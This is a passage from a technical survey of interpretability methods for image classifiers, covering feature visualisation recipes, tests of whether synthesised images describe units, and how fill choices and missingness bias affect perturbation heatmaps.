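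The loop needs only a number to maximise and a gradient, so it also works on newer networks such as transformers. Zhu and Cangelosi ran it for 1,000 steps on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. A transformer has no channels in the ordinary sense, so they took one position in each patch's list of numbers and combined its values over all patches. Maximising the "ladybug" output produced red and black spots in all four networks. The transformer's pictures were more diffuse, which they attribute to its global processing. MACO's results suggest another possible cause, since the unconstrained Fourier recipe lets high frequencies through on transformers. In pathology, *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) applies the Fourier recipe to transformers that classify tissue images.

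A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, like the one that responds to cats, foxes and cars. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network meant to separate them. It rewrites a layer's activations as a list of features, with a penalty that keeps most of them near zero for any one image. To visualise a feature, the researcher attaches the autoencoder to the network and maximises the feature's value instead of a neuron's. Flovik does this for ResNet-18, using both penalties described earlier in this section and applying padding, jitter, scaling and rotation at each step. For the transformer in the same study, Flovik uses a heatmap as the visual check.

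The extra network doesn't remove the dependence on regularisers. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) penalises Fourier coefficients and pixel brightness, each with a weight of 0.0001, using the brightness penalty to produce dark backgrounds. A reader who didn't know this might conclude that the features prefer isolated objects on black. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) handles this issue well when it visualises features inside an image generator. It uses the same recipe to make one picture from a raw channel and another from an autoencoder feature of the same layer, so the recipe can't account for a difference between them.

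### Settings for one run

*Feature Visualization* used the following settings for most of its images. They are a sensible starting point for an older convolutional network, but a transformer will probably also need MACO's constraint.

- **Target:** one whole channel, before any softmax.
- **Start:** random noise.
- **Image storage:** weighted Fourier coefficients, with the colours decorrelated.
- **Step rule:** Adam, which adapts the step for each coefficient to its recent gradients, with a learning rate of 0.05.
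- **Length:** 2,560 steps.
- **Transformations at every step, in this order:**
  1. Pad the image by 16 pixels.
  2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
  3. Scale it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05, chosen at random.
  4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
  5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
  6. Crop off the padding.
- **To record with the picture:** the network and layer, the random seed, the image size, the weight of every penalty, any reference photographs or generator, and any masking or colour change made after the run.

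## Testing whether synthesised images describe the network

The settings above produce a picture for almost any unit, but the picture may have little to do with how the unit responds to photographs. One way to test this is to compare how the picture and real photographs activate units throughout the network. Another is to show people the picture and see whether they can predict the unit's response to new photographs. There is also a mathematical limit on what any picture of a unit's maximum can guarantee.

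### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues start from the idea that a synthesised image of a cat can explain how a network recognises cats only if the network processes it much like a photograph of a cat. The photograph activates units for paws, fur and other features in the middle layers, and these feed the "cat" output. If the synthesised image gets a high "cat" score through different units, it shows a way of producing the score that the network doesn't use for photographs.

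They run the check on output units, because an output unit has a known meaning and an inner one usually doesn't. For each layer, the steps are:

1. Correlate the layer's activations for pairs of photographs from the same class, and average the results to get $s_{\text{same}}$.
2. Do the same for pairs of photographs from different classes to get $s_{\text{diff}}$.
3. Do the same for pairs made of a photograph and a synthesised image of its class to get $s_{\text{syn}}$.
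4. Rescale the last number using the other two:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{s_{\text{syn}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}$$

A result of 1 means the synthesised image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of something else does.

The correlation is Spearman's, which compares the order of the activations and ignores their size. Suppose a layer has five values. A photograph produces 0.0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4, and a synthesised image produces 3, 9, 2, 20 and 14. From lowest to highest, the photograph's values rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the synthesised image's rank 2, 3, 1, 5, 4. The squared differences in rank add up to 8, so the correlation is

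$$1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{5 \times (5^2 - 1)} = 0.6$$

If $s_{\text{same}}$ is 0.7 and $s_{\text{diff}}$ is 0.5 in this layer, the rescaled similarity is 0.5. The synthesised image's much larger activations make no difference. Geirhos and colleagues also tried Pearson correlation and cosine similarity, which do depend on the values themselves, and got the same overall result.

They applied the check to Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet), using the recipe from *Feature Visualization* to synthesise ten images for each of ten randomly chosen classes. They compared only a sample of pairs because they estimated that comparing every pair of validation photographs in all 138 layers and sub-layers would take about 1,800 years. They also left out photographs that the network misclassified, and the few layers where $s_{\text{same}}$ and $s_{\text{diff}}$ were so close that the rescaled number would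 have been unstable.

The similarity stayed near 0 through about the first two thirds of the network, then rose. In many of these early and middle layers, photographs of cats were no more similar to synthesised cats than to photographs of flowers or pizza. Low similarity in the earliest layers would be acceptable, because a synthesised image can have odd colours and edges and still show the right object. Low similarity in the middle layers is more worrying, because *Feature Visualization* describes units there as responding to textures and parts of objects, which a good picture of a cat should share with photographs of cats. The rise near the end is weaker evidence for the pictures than it may seem, because the images were optimised for an output unit, which the last layers feed directly.

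The low similarity might arise simply because synthesised images are out-of-distribution. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by recomputing $s_{\text{same}}$ and $s_{\text{diff}}$ with photographs from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for classifiers, and NINCO contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class were far more similar to each other than synthesised images were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. They conclude that an ordinary shift in the data can't explain the result. But this control compares unfamiliar photographs with one another, whereas the main check compares an unfamiliar image with a familiar one. A closer control would compare, say, drawings of cats with photographs of cats. If drawings also scored near 0 in the middle layers, the low score would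 be weaker evidence against synthesised images in particular.

Failing the check counts against a method because the method is supposed to explain how the network processes photographs, and the check directly measures whether the network processes the synthesised images similarly. Passing proves much less. Suppose every cow in the training data stands on grass, and the "cow" unit responds only to the grass. A realistic synthesised image of a cow on grass would activate the same units as the photographs and pass, but it would mislead anyone who concluded that the unit responds to the cow. Geirhos and colleagues give this example and describe the check as necessary but not sufficient, like an X-ray that can reveal a fracture but can't show that a patient is healthy.

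A pass would mean even less for VITAL, which optimises images so that each channel's spread of values matches that of photographs. The check measures nearly the same thing, though it also takes account of where in the image each activation occurs. A high similarity would therefore mainly confirm that the optimisation worked.

The published result covers only one recipe and the output units of one network, Inception-V1. It is good evidence that the network processes this recipe's class pictures along an unusual path, but weaker evidence about inner units or newer methods.

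### What the highest and lowest points leave open

A better optimiser wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. A synthesised image is an estimate of the input that gives a unit its highest activation, and reversing the procedure estimates the input that gives the lowest. Geirhos and colleagues work out what someone with both images and their activation values can infer about the unit's response to any other input.

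Take two units that each have a single input $x$ between 0 and 1:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 0.1x & x \le 0.5 \\ 0.05 + 1.9(x - 0.5) & x > 0.5 \end{cases} \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 1.9x & x \le 0.5 \\ 0.95 + 0.1(x - 0.5) & x > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Both functions increase all the way from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, so they have the same highest and lowest points and the same feature visualisations. At $x = 0.5$, however, $f$ is 0.05 and $g$ is 0.95. Someone who has only the two extremes must make the same prediction for both units. A prediction of 0.5 is wrong by 0.45 for each, and any other prediction is further off for one of them. In general, if two functions share their extremes, the error for at least one of them is at least half the largest gap between them.

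One prediction is always available without looking at either picture, which is the midpoint between the highest and lowest activation. If the lowest activation is $a$ and the highest is $b$, this guess is never wrong by more than half the range:

$$\left| f(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}(a + b) \right| \le \tfrac{1}{2}(b - a)$$

Geirhos and colleagues prove that for a unit in an arbitrary neural network, no rule for predicting activations from the pictures can guarantee an error smaller than half the unit's activation range. For any such unit and any such rule, there is another possible unit with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range at some input. The pictures don't even guarantee a correct answer about whether the activation for a new input is nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

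They repeat the analysis for narrower classes of function, to find out how much a person would need to know about a unit beforehand.

| What is known about the unit | Exact value guaranteed? | Value within a chosen error? | Nearer the top or the bottom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network | No | No | No |
| It belongs to a network that fits its training distribution as well as possible | No | No | No |
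| It can't change faster than a known rate $L$ | No | No | Only if $L$ is small |
| It consists of flat or sloping linear pieces | No | No | No |
| It only increases, or only decreases | No | No | No |
| It is convex (it never rises above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No | No |
| It is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
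| It is constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The example illustrates the row about the rate of change. If $f$ couldn't rise faster than 1 per unit of $x$, it would have to be the straight line $f(x) = x$ to fit both extremes, and its value at the midpoint would be 0.5. If the limit is at least twice the average slope between the extremes, the midpoint prediction again gives the best guarantee. Convexity helps a little by ruling out $g$, but the error can still be as large as a quarter of the range.

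The weighted sum is more surprising, since it is about the simplest unit a network can have. With inputs between 0 and 1, $0.9x_1 - 0.1x_2 + 0.1$ and $0.1x_1 - 0.9x_2 + 0.9$ both have their minimum (0) at $x_1 = 0, x_2 = 1$ and their maximum (1) at $x_1 = 1, x_2 = 0$. But when both inputs are 1, the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. The pictures show whether each input raises or lowers the unit's output, but not by how much.

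Showing more pictures doesn't remove the problem, because two functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still differ near them. Geirhos and colleagues therefore expect the result to extend to sets of synthesised images and to the photographs that excite a unit most.

These are worst-case results, and the predictions may be much more accurate for a trained network. The theorem shows that the prediction would fail for some unit with the same extremes, but not that training is likely to produce such a unit. It also measures the error only at the single worst input, which might look nothing like a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge the first limitation. They reply that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they leave open the question of how often training produces them.

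The theorem is therefore a good reason to reject the claim that a synthesised image is enough to understand an unknown unit, but a poor basis for estimating how often the image misleads in practice. Worst cases matter to an outside auditor, because a developer can alter a network so that its synthesised images mislead while its ordinary behaviour stays the same. For networks that nobody has tampered with, the error rate has to be measured by experiment.

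### Can people predict what a unit responds to?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people can use synthesised images to predict what excites a channel of Inception-V1. On one side of the screen, participants saw nine images that strongly excite the channel, and on the other, nine that give it its lowest activations. In each trial, these reference images were either all synthesised or all photographs. Two new photographs appeared in the middle, one from each end of the channel's range, and participants had to choose the one that excites the channel more, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

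Synthesised images helped participants a good deal in the first experiment (82% correct answers), but photographs helped more (92%). Participants were also more confident with photographs and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. In a second experiment with 23 people, 72% of answers were correct with synthesised images and 91% with photographs. These figures fell to 64% and 73% when participants saw only a single highly activating image, the way many publications present a unit. Neither experience with neural networks nor choosing channels with especially clear pictures made a significant difference.

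Photographs may have an unfair advantage in this task. If the reference photographs all show dogs on lawns and one of the two new photographs does too, a participant can match them without knowing whether the channel responds to the dog or the lawn. Avoiding this confusion is supposed to be the main benefit of synthesised images. Borowski and colleagues reasonably defend the comparison by saying that people mostly want to understand how units behave on natural images, but their test can't show whether synthesised images are better at isolating what causes a unit to respond.

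*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) was a follow-up designed to answer that question. Both options were now copies of the same photograph, one that strongly excites the channel. One copy had a 90 by 90 pixel patch where it lowers the activation most, and the other had the patch where it leaves the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that excites the channel more, so matching the general scene no longer helped. They saw either nine reference images of one type or none, and each condition had 50 crowd workers.

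| Experiment | People | Synthesised images | Photographs | No reference images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | 10 | 82% | 92% | close to 50% |
| Second experiment, nine high and nine low images | 23 | 72% | 91% | – |
| Second experiment, one high image | 23 | 64% | 73% | – |
| Patch experiment, crowd workers | 50 per condition | 67% | 67% | 60% |
| Patch experiment, two of the researchers | 2 | 69% | 73% | 62% |

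Among the crowd workers, photographs no longer had an advantage over synthesised images, and neither did synthesised images over photographs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. By that measure, both kinds of image raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points. Two simple rules that use no reference images did nearly as well as the workers did with them. Choosing the copy in which the patch covers less of the main object was right 63% of the time, and so was choosing the copy in which it covers the area with less contrast.

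This experiment also depends on a perturbation. The patch has the average colour of the pixels it covers, but like the grey square on the Pomeranian, it adds edges that can affect the activation and therefore which answer counts as correct. The patch may also be too large or the wrong shape to cover exactly the feature that matters, so the task is an imprecise test of causal understanding. The synthesised images didn't help people isolate a cause here, but that result covers only this recipe and this kind of intervention.

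### Other networks and harder questions

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether newer networks are easier to understand than Inception-V1. They repeated the original task, without patches, on 767 units from nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and neither larger networks nor larger training sets improved this. People did worse with synthesised images than with photographs for every network tested with both. The researchers made no synthesised images for the vision transformers because they found no generally accepted method.

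One of the networks was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. Its synthesised images were significantly more useful than those from an ordinary ResNet-50, but still much less useful than photographs. One would expect the improvement if the bare optimisation exploits the same weaknesses as adversarial examples.

The more important finding is that accuracy dropped sharply when the questions were made slightly harder. In the standard version, the two new photographs are the ones that activate the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the task on two networks with photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation, which are still unusually strong examples, and left the reference images unchanged. With synthesised reference images, accuracy fell almost to chance. It also fell sharply with reference photographs, and fell further as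 the questions became harder.

This is the problem described in the theory, seen here in trained networks rather than invented functions. Knowing what a unit's extremes look like helps people recognise other extremes, but is little help with the rest of its range. The less extreme photographs might, however, belong to a separate kind of behaviour, as they would if a unit responded very strongly to cats and moderately to cars. The activations gave no sign of this, since they tapered off smoothly from a single peak, but that doesn't rule it out, because two kinds of content could produce overlapping activations.

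There is weak evidence that simpler units are easier to predict. For 84 Inception-V1 units with human scores, Geirhos and colleagues ran the optimisation from the 20 photographs that activate each unit most, and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction between steps. People did better on units whose gradient turned less at the very beginning, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the score. The correlation was weaker over all 512 steps, and another measure of the path's straightness had no relationship with the scores. The researchers regard the result as preliminary.

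### Do newer methods help people more?

Görgün and colleagues reran the patch experiment in 2025 with pictures from VITAL and three older methods. Their 42 participants answered questions about four class units and nine inner units of ResNet50.

| Pictures | Correct, class units | Correct, inner units | Mean confidence for inner units (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier recipe | 90.5% | 87.3% | 2.05 |
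| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% | 2.14 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | – | – |
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% | 2.43 |

VITAL came first or joint first in both comparisons, but the differences are small. The percentages are consistent with 42 answers per method for class units and 126 for inner units. If those are the totals, VITAL beat MACO by three answers on the class units and eight on the inner units. The comparison used only nine inner units, so a different selection could easily change the gap.

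The older methods also scored highly here. The Fourier recipe reached 87% on inner units, compared with 67% for crowd workers in the 2021 experiment. The network, units and participants were all different, so the new questions may have been easier. Without a condition in which people see no pictures, it is impossible to tell how much of the 95% is due to VITAL and how much to the questions. A comparison with photographs would be equally important, because a researcher who has VITAL's reference photographs could show those instead.

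In a separate study, Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to rate pictures and describe them in their own words. VITAL was clearly better than the other methods at making pictures that people matched to the right class. For inner units, participants rated how well each picture reflected the image patches that excite the unit most. VITAL uses such patches as its references, so a high rating is evidence that it achieved its aim, but weaker evidence that people can predict what the unit will do. The free descriptions are a better test of readability because participants didn't know the class, but they also measure whether people recognise the content, not whether the network uses it.

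### Pairing synthesised images with photographs

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesised images to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining the images with examples from the dataset. But combining the two did not improve participants' predictions in the patch experiment. Participants who saw five photographs and four synthesised images were right 67% of the time, the same as with either kind alone.

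The better reason to compare photographs with synthesised images is that they tend to mislead in different ways. A set of photographs may all contain grass because the objects that excite the unit usually stand on it. A synthesised image may contain repeated eyes or soft patches of colour because of the regulariser. If fur appears in both, neither explanation accounts for it easily. If grass appears only in the photographs, the researcher can test whether the unit responds to the grass itself. VITAL weakens this safeguard because its pictures are derived partly from the photographs and can pick up grass from them.

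The human experiments suggest that showing nine photographs works better than showing one, and that adding photographs with low activation also helps. The results at the 99th percentile are a reason to include photographs from the middle of the activation range, which published figures often leave out. A unit that looks like a fur detector from its top nine photographs may also respond moderately to carpets, grass and gravel, in which case "fine texture" is a better label.

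Confirming the label requires photographs that were not used to choose it. A researcher who thinks a unit detects fur can collect new photographs with and without fur, predict which ones will activate the unit more, and then run the network. Li and colleagues did this when they tested InceptionV3 on photographs of plain grass. Because the prediction could have failed, its success was more convincing than the grass-like dashes in the synthesised balls.

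## Choosing what stands in for removed pixels

Most heatmaps depend on removing part of an image, but a convolutional network can't accept a missing pixel because its filters need a number at every position. So the researcher has to fill the gap with other pixel values, and the network responds to those as well.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) judged a fill by how well it removes the information in the region and how close it keeps the altered image to the images the network trained on. They measured the first by how much the network's output scores shrank, and the second by the distance, in the network's internal features, to the nearest training image. Among the common fills they tried, those that removed more information also moved the image further from the training data, so a researcher choosing among them has to decide which criterion matters more.

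### Constant colour, noise and blur

Fong and Vedaldi define three operators. Here $x(u)$ is the original value of pixel $u$, and $m(u)$ is its mask value:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{constant:}\quad & x'(u) = m(u)\,x(u) + (1-m(u))\,\mu \\
\text{noise:}\quad & x'(u) = m(u)\,x(u) + (1-m(u))\,\eta(u) \\
\text{blur:}\quad & x'(u) = \sum_v g_{\sigma(u)}(v-u)\,x(v), \qquad \sigma(u) = \sigma_0\,(1-m(u))
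\end{aligned}
$$

The constant $\mu$ is an average colour, $\eta(u)$ is a separate random number for each pixel, and $g_\sigma$ is a bell-shaped set of weights that add up to 1 and have standard deviation $\sigma$. Fong and Vedaldi set the maximum width $\sigma_0$ to 10 pixels. Their printed formula has a blur width of $\sigma_0 m(u)$, which blurs a pixel most where the mask is 1. In the other two operators, a mask value of 1 keeps the pixel, so anyone who copies the printed formula into code will blur the regions they meant to keep. The version above uses $1-m(u)$ so that 1 means "keep" in all three operators.

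*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) blurs the whole image once and mixes the blurred copy with the original in proportions set by the mask. This gives the same result as varying the blur width with the mask when the mask is 0 or 1, but not in between. At $m = 0.5$, one-pixel black and white stripes keep about half their contrast under mixing and almost none under a blur of half the width.

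A constant fill removes everything inside the region, including colour and texture. But it leaves the outline, since a grey patch cut along the edge of a bird still has the shape of a bird. It also adds a flat area and a sharp border.

Papers often call this fill "zero", which can mean two colours. Many classifiers subtract the average colour of their training images before the first layer. Zero is black before that step and grey after it. Agarwal and Nguyen use the grey. The usual argument for zero is that it contributes nothing to a weighted sum. Jain and colleagues reply that the choice is still arbitrary if the network adds constants, as most do, or if only part of the image is zero.

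Like a constant value, noise destroys the region's content and leaves its outline, but it adds fine texture instead of a flat area. The result changes with every draw, so a heatmap made with noise should average over several draws. Some papers add noise to the pixels instead of replacing them, which leaves the original values partly visible.

Blur destroys fine detail but leaves colour and coarse layout. A blur with a width of 10 pixels keeps 82% of the strength of a wave pattern that repeats every 100 pixels, 45% if it repeats every 50 pixels, and less than 1% if it repeats every 20. Networks can often recognise an image from what remains. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 photographs completely at this width, the average confidence was still 0.32, compared with 0.001 for a random guess among ImageNet's categories. If a network recognises a Pomeranian by its orange colour, a blur heatmap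 may show the fur as unimportant, because blurring it leaves the colour.

Blur has the advantage of adding few sharp edges. Fong and Vedaldi found that constant and noise fills produce artefacts more easily because they create strong colour contrasts. In one of their examples, the optimised mask lowered the network's output by creating sharp shapes in the sky instead of deleting a pole.

A blur's strength depends on the size of its window as well as the width of its bell curve. Jain and colleagues also used a width of 10 pixels, but their window was only 21 pixels across, which cuts the curve off at about one standard deviation on each side. The remaining weights have a standard deviation of about 5.6 pixels, so the blur is a good deal weaker than a full 10-pixel one.

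### Fills made from real pixels

A local average replaces a removed pixel with the mean of the pixels around it that the mask keeps:

$$b(u) = \frac{\sum_{v \in W(u)} m(v)\,x(v)}{\sum_{v \in W(u)} m(v)}$$

where $W(u)$ is a window around $u$ and the mask contains only 0s and 1s. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, use a window of 15 by 15 pixels. This fill destroys detail, leaves the approximate colour of the surroundings and adds a smooth patch with a faint border. In the middle of a large gap the window contains no kept pixels at all, so the formula needs a bigger window or a fallback.

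The term "local mean" is not standard. Picard and colleagues use it for the average colour of the whole image. LIME, a method that switches image segments off at random and fits a linear model to the outputs, by default fills each switched-off segment with that segment's own average colour. A sticking plaster then becomes a plain shape of the same colour in the same place, which may still be recognisable.

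Shuffling rearranges the pixels of a region $R$ at random, so that $x'(u) = x(\pi(u))$, where $\pi$ is a random reordering of the positions in $R$. This destroys the arrangement and adds a grainy texture, but keeps the amount of each colour the same. It has no effect on a patch of even blue sky. Picard and colleagues also test shuffling across the whole image, which brings in colours from outside the region, and scrambling either the phases or the magnitudes of the wave patterns that make up the image. Scrambling the phases destroys shapes but keeps the mix of coarse and fine detail. Scrambling the magnitudes changes that mix but may leave objects recognisable.

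Filling the region with a patch from another photograph uses the constant operator with $\mu$ replaced by $x_k(u)$, the pixel at the same position in a donor image $k$. This destroys the original content completely but adds real content, so a patch with a cat in it is evidence for "cat". Averaging the output over many donor images reduces this problem but requires one run of the network per donor. Each composite image still has borders that ordinary photographs don't have. Choosing the donor deliberately can be more informative than choosing it at random, for example to find out what happens when grass replaces snow.

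### The same three pixels under different baselines

A very small linear model is enough to show how much the fill matters. Suppose the score is $f = 2x_1 - x_2 + 3x_3$ and the image is $x = (0, 0.8, 1)$, so $f = 2.2$. Replacing pixel $i$ alone with a baseline value $b_i$ lowers the score by

$$\Delta_i = w_i\,(x_i - b_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the pixel's weight. The last row of the table uses the average of the pixel and its two neighbours, and repeats the edge pixels where a neighbour is missing. (Unlike the local average above, it includes the pixel itself.) Its baseline values are about 0.27, 0.6 and 0.93.

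| Baseline | Drop for pixel 1 | Drop for pixel 2 | Drop for pixel 3 | Sum of drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0 | −0.8 | 3 | 2.2 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | −1 | −0.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| White (1) | −2 | 0.2 | 0 | −1.8 |
| Three-pixel average | −0.53 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.53 |

Pixel 3 has the largest weight and supports the score most when the baseline is black. When the baseline is white, it gets zero, because it is already white and replacing it changes nothing. Pixel 1, which is black, gets zero in the first row for the same reason. Any pixel that matches the baseline looks irrelevant, whatever its weight. Pixel 2 counts against the score in three rows and for it in one.

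Replacing pixels with the local average causes a similar problem. Pixel 3 resembles its neighbours, so its drop shrinks from 3 to 0.2. In a photograph, the inside of a large, evenly coloured object would get low values and its edges high ones, even if the network weighted all the object's pixels equally.

All the rows are correct. The drops in each row add up to the image's score minus the score of an image made entirely of that row's baseline values, and this difference varies with the baseline. The drops add up to 2.2 in the black row, because the image scores 2.2 more than a black image, and to −1.8 in the white row, because it scores 1.8 less than a white one.

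If the researcher replaces the pixel with random noise between 0 and 1, the average drops equal those in the table's mid-grey row, but the drop for pixel 2 is positive in one draw out of five. If the researcher adds the noise to the pixel instead, the average drops are −1, 0.5 and −1.5, which depend only on the weights and not on the image. Picard and colleagues use this difference between replacing and adding to show that the choice of fill decides which heatmap method scores best, even for a linear model.

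An easy precaution is to compute the heatmap twice, once with black replacing the removed pixels and once with white. In a linear model, only a pixel with zero weight scores zero both times. This isn't guaranteed in real networks, but a region that matters in only one of the heatmaps is worth checking further before it is called irrelevant.

### Missingness bias, and dropping tokens instead

In a real network, the fill can also change the output in ways that have little to do with the pixels it hides, an effect Jain and colleagues call missingness bias. They measured it in ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 26 million parameters, and ViT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million, by gradually removing patches of 16 by 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. For ResNet-50, they blacked the patches out. ViT-S can process an image with patches missing, which convolutional networks can't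 do, so they left the patches out of its input.

A vision transformer turns each patch of the image into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its attention layers then mix information between tokens. If $K$ is the set of tokens present, the layer computes for token $i$

$$o_i = \sum_{j \in K} a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \in K} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

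where $v_j$ is the information from token $j$ and $s_{ij}$ measures how relevant it is to token $i$. Nothing in the formula fixes the size of $K$. To remove a patch, the researcher deletes its token after the positions are in place, and the weights $a_{ij}$ still add up to 1 over the rest. A black patch, by contrast, keeps its token and its share of the weight.

With 25% of the image black, most of ResNet-50's changed predictions were unrelated to the original label, according to WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. When ViT-S changed its prediction, the new label was usually close in meaning, such as "sea slug" for a flatworm. ResNet-50 also changed its predictions quickly when the least important patches were removed first, which is hard to explain by lost information. The pattern held for other convolutional networks, for patches between 14 and 56 pixels wide, and for patches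 filled with the average colour or random colours. Very large patches and blur reduced the bias in ResNet-50 but didn't remove it.

This comparison changes both the network and the method of removal, so Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S with blacked-out patches. The bias was already much smaller than in ResNet-50, and dropping tokens reduced it further. Part of the advantage therefore comes from the transformer and the rest from dropping tokens.

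The bias also affects heatmaps. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours, each with red, green and blue either fully on or fully off, and compared the top regions for all 28 pairs of colours. ResNet-50's heatmaps agreed with each other hardly more than random ones would. Dropping tokens instead of filling regions with a colour gave perfect agreement, but only because there was no colour to vary, so this agreement isn't evidence that the heatmaps were right.

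Token dropping can only keep or remove whole patches, so it can't be used with masks that take values between 0 and 1. Removing a region that cuts across patches also removes the rest of every patch it touches. The remaining tokens keep their positions, so the network could in principle still infer the shape of the removed region. A network that always trained on complete sets of tokens may also respond oddly when only a few remain, so *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) goes further than the measurements support when it states that discarding tokens causes no missingness bias at all.

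For a convolutional network, the alternative is to retrain it with patches missing. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with a random half of the patches blacked out, and its predictions became much more stable. But a heatmap of the retrained network may not describe the original.

### Correcting the outputs instead of the fill

Later work tries to keep both the network and the fill, and repair the output. Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class on masked images, $q_c$, with how often it does so on clean ones, $p_c$:

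$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \ln \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

If a classifier labels half of the clean scans "tumor" and only 20% of the masked ones, the bias is $0.2 \ln 0.4 + 0.8 \ln 1.6$, or about 0.19. The bias depends only on the share of scans that get each label. If masking swapped the label on every scan, half would still be labeled "tumor" and the bias would be zero.

Sridhar and colleagues' correction, MCal, replaces the network's scores $z$ with $Wz + b$, and fits $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected label for a masked image matches the original label for the clean one. With two classes, there are six numbers to fit. On medical images, text and tables, MCal often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining did. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the bias is often a superficial error in the outputs. However, the target label stays "tumor" even when black patches cover the tumour, so the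 correction may also hide some of the effect that a heatmap is supposed to show.

Their image classifier was a vision transformer, so blacking out patches can distort transformers' predictions too. Choosing a fill colour that the model has already seen isn't enough to prevent this. Some of the brain scans already contained black areas, but black patches still pushed the predictions towards "healthy".

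Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, look at confidence instead of labels. When a calibrated classifier's confidence is 80%, it is right about 80% of the time. Their method, ReCalX, divides the scores by a number $T$ before softmax, with a different $T$ for each of ten levels of masking. For the untouched Pomeranian photograph, whose scores are 4, 2 and 1, $T = 2$ lowers the probability of "Pomeranian" from 0.84 to 0.63. The order of the classes stays the same, so unlike MCal, ReCalX can't repair a wrong label.

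The table gives the largest calibration error at any level of masking, where 0 is perfect.

| Network | Zero fill | Blur | Zero fill, after ReCalX | Blur, after ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.416 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| DenseNet121 (convolutional) | 0.377 | 0.071 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.037 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| SigLIP (matches images with text) | 0.201 | 0.055 | 0.030 | 0.010 |

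Blur causes much smaller errors than zero fill in three of the networks but makes no difference in ResNet50, so the better fill for one network may not be better for another. Calibrating on ordinary images isn't a substitute, since it raised the largest error from 0.262 to 0.306 for the ViT with zero fill. ReCalX also made heatmaps more stable under tiny changes to the image, though a stable heatmap can still be wrong.

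### Black patches in satellite images and tissue slides

Blacking out pixels that show a class can also raise the network's output for that class. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) put a black rectangle over part of a field in an aerial image, and the network's output for "agricultural land" rose from 0.90 to 0.99. With most of the image black, the output was still 0.38. A heatmap made from the first comparison would count the covered part of the field as evidence against "agricultural land".

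Part of the explanation is that farmland covers a large area, so blacking out one patch leaves plenty of it visible. That explains why the output doesn't fall, but not why it would rise. Klotz and colleagues attribute the rise to the network's unpredictable response to the black fill. They also point out that zero may be physically meaningless. In a thermal image it doesn't mean "nothing here", and near-infrared bands always record some radiation.

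Similarly, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) warn in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* that black or solid-colour patches on microscope slide images don't look like tissue and distort the heatmap.

### The case for generative infill

An inpainting network fills a gap with content that fits the surroundings. Chang and colleagues argue for it by asking what the classifier's output would be if region $r$ were simply unknown. The answer is an average over everything that might plausibly be there:

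$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})}\big[\, p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}, x_r) \,\big]$$

where $c$ is the class, $x_r$ is the content of the region and $x_{\setminus r}$ is the rest of the image. An inpainting network supplies the guesses for $x_r$. Suppose a gap in a photograph of a pond would contain a duck 60% of the time and water 40% of the time, and the probability of "duck" is 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The average is 0.58. If the original output was 0.9, the region gets a score of 0.32. Patches from random photographs also give an average, but one that ignores the pond.

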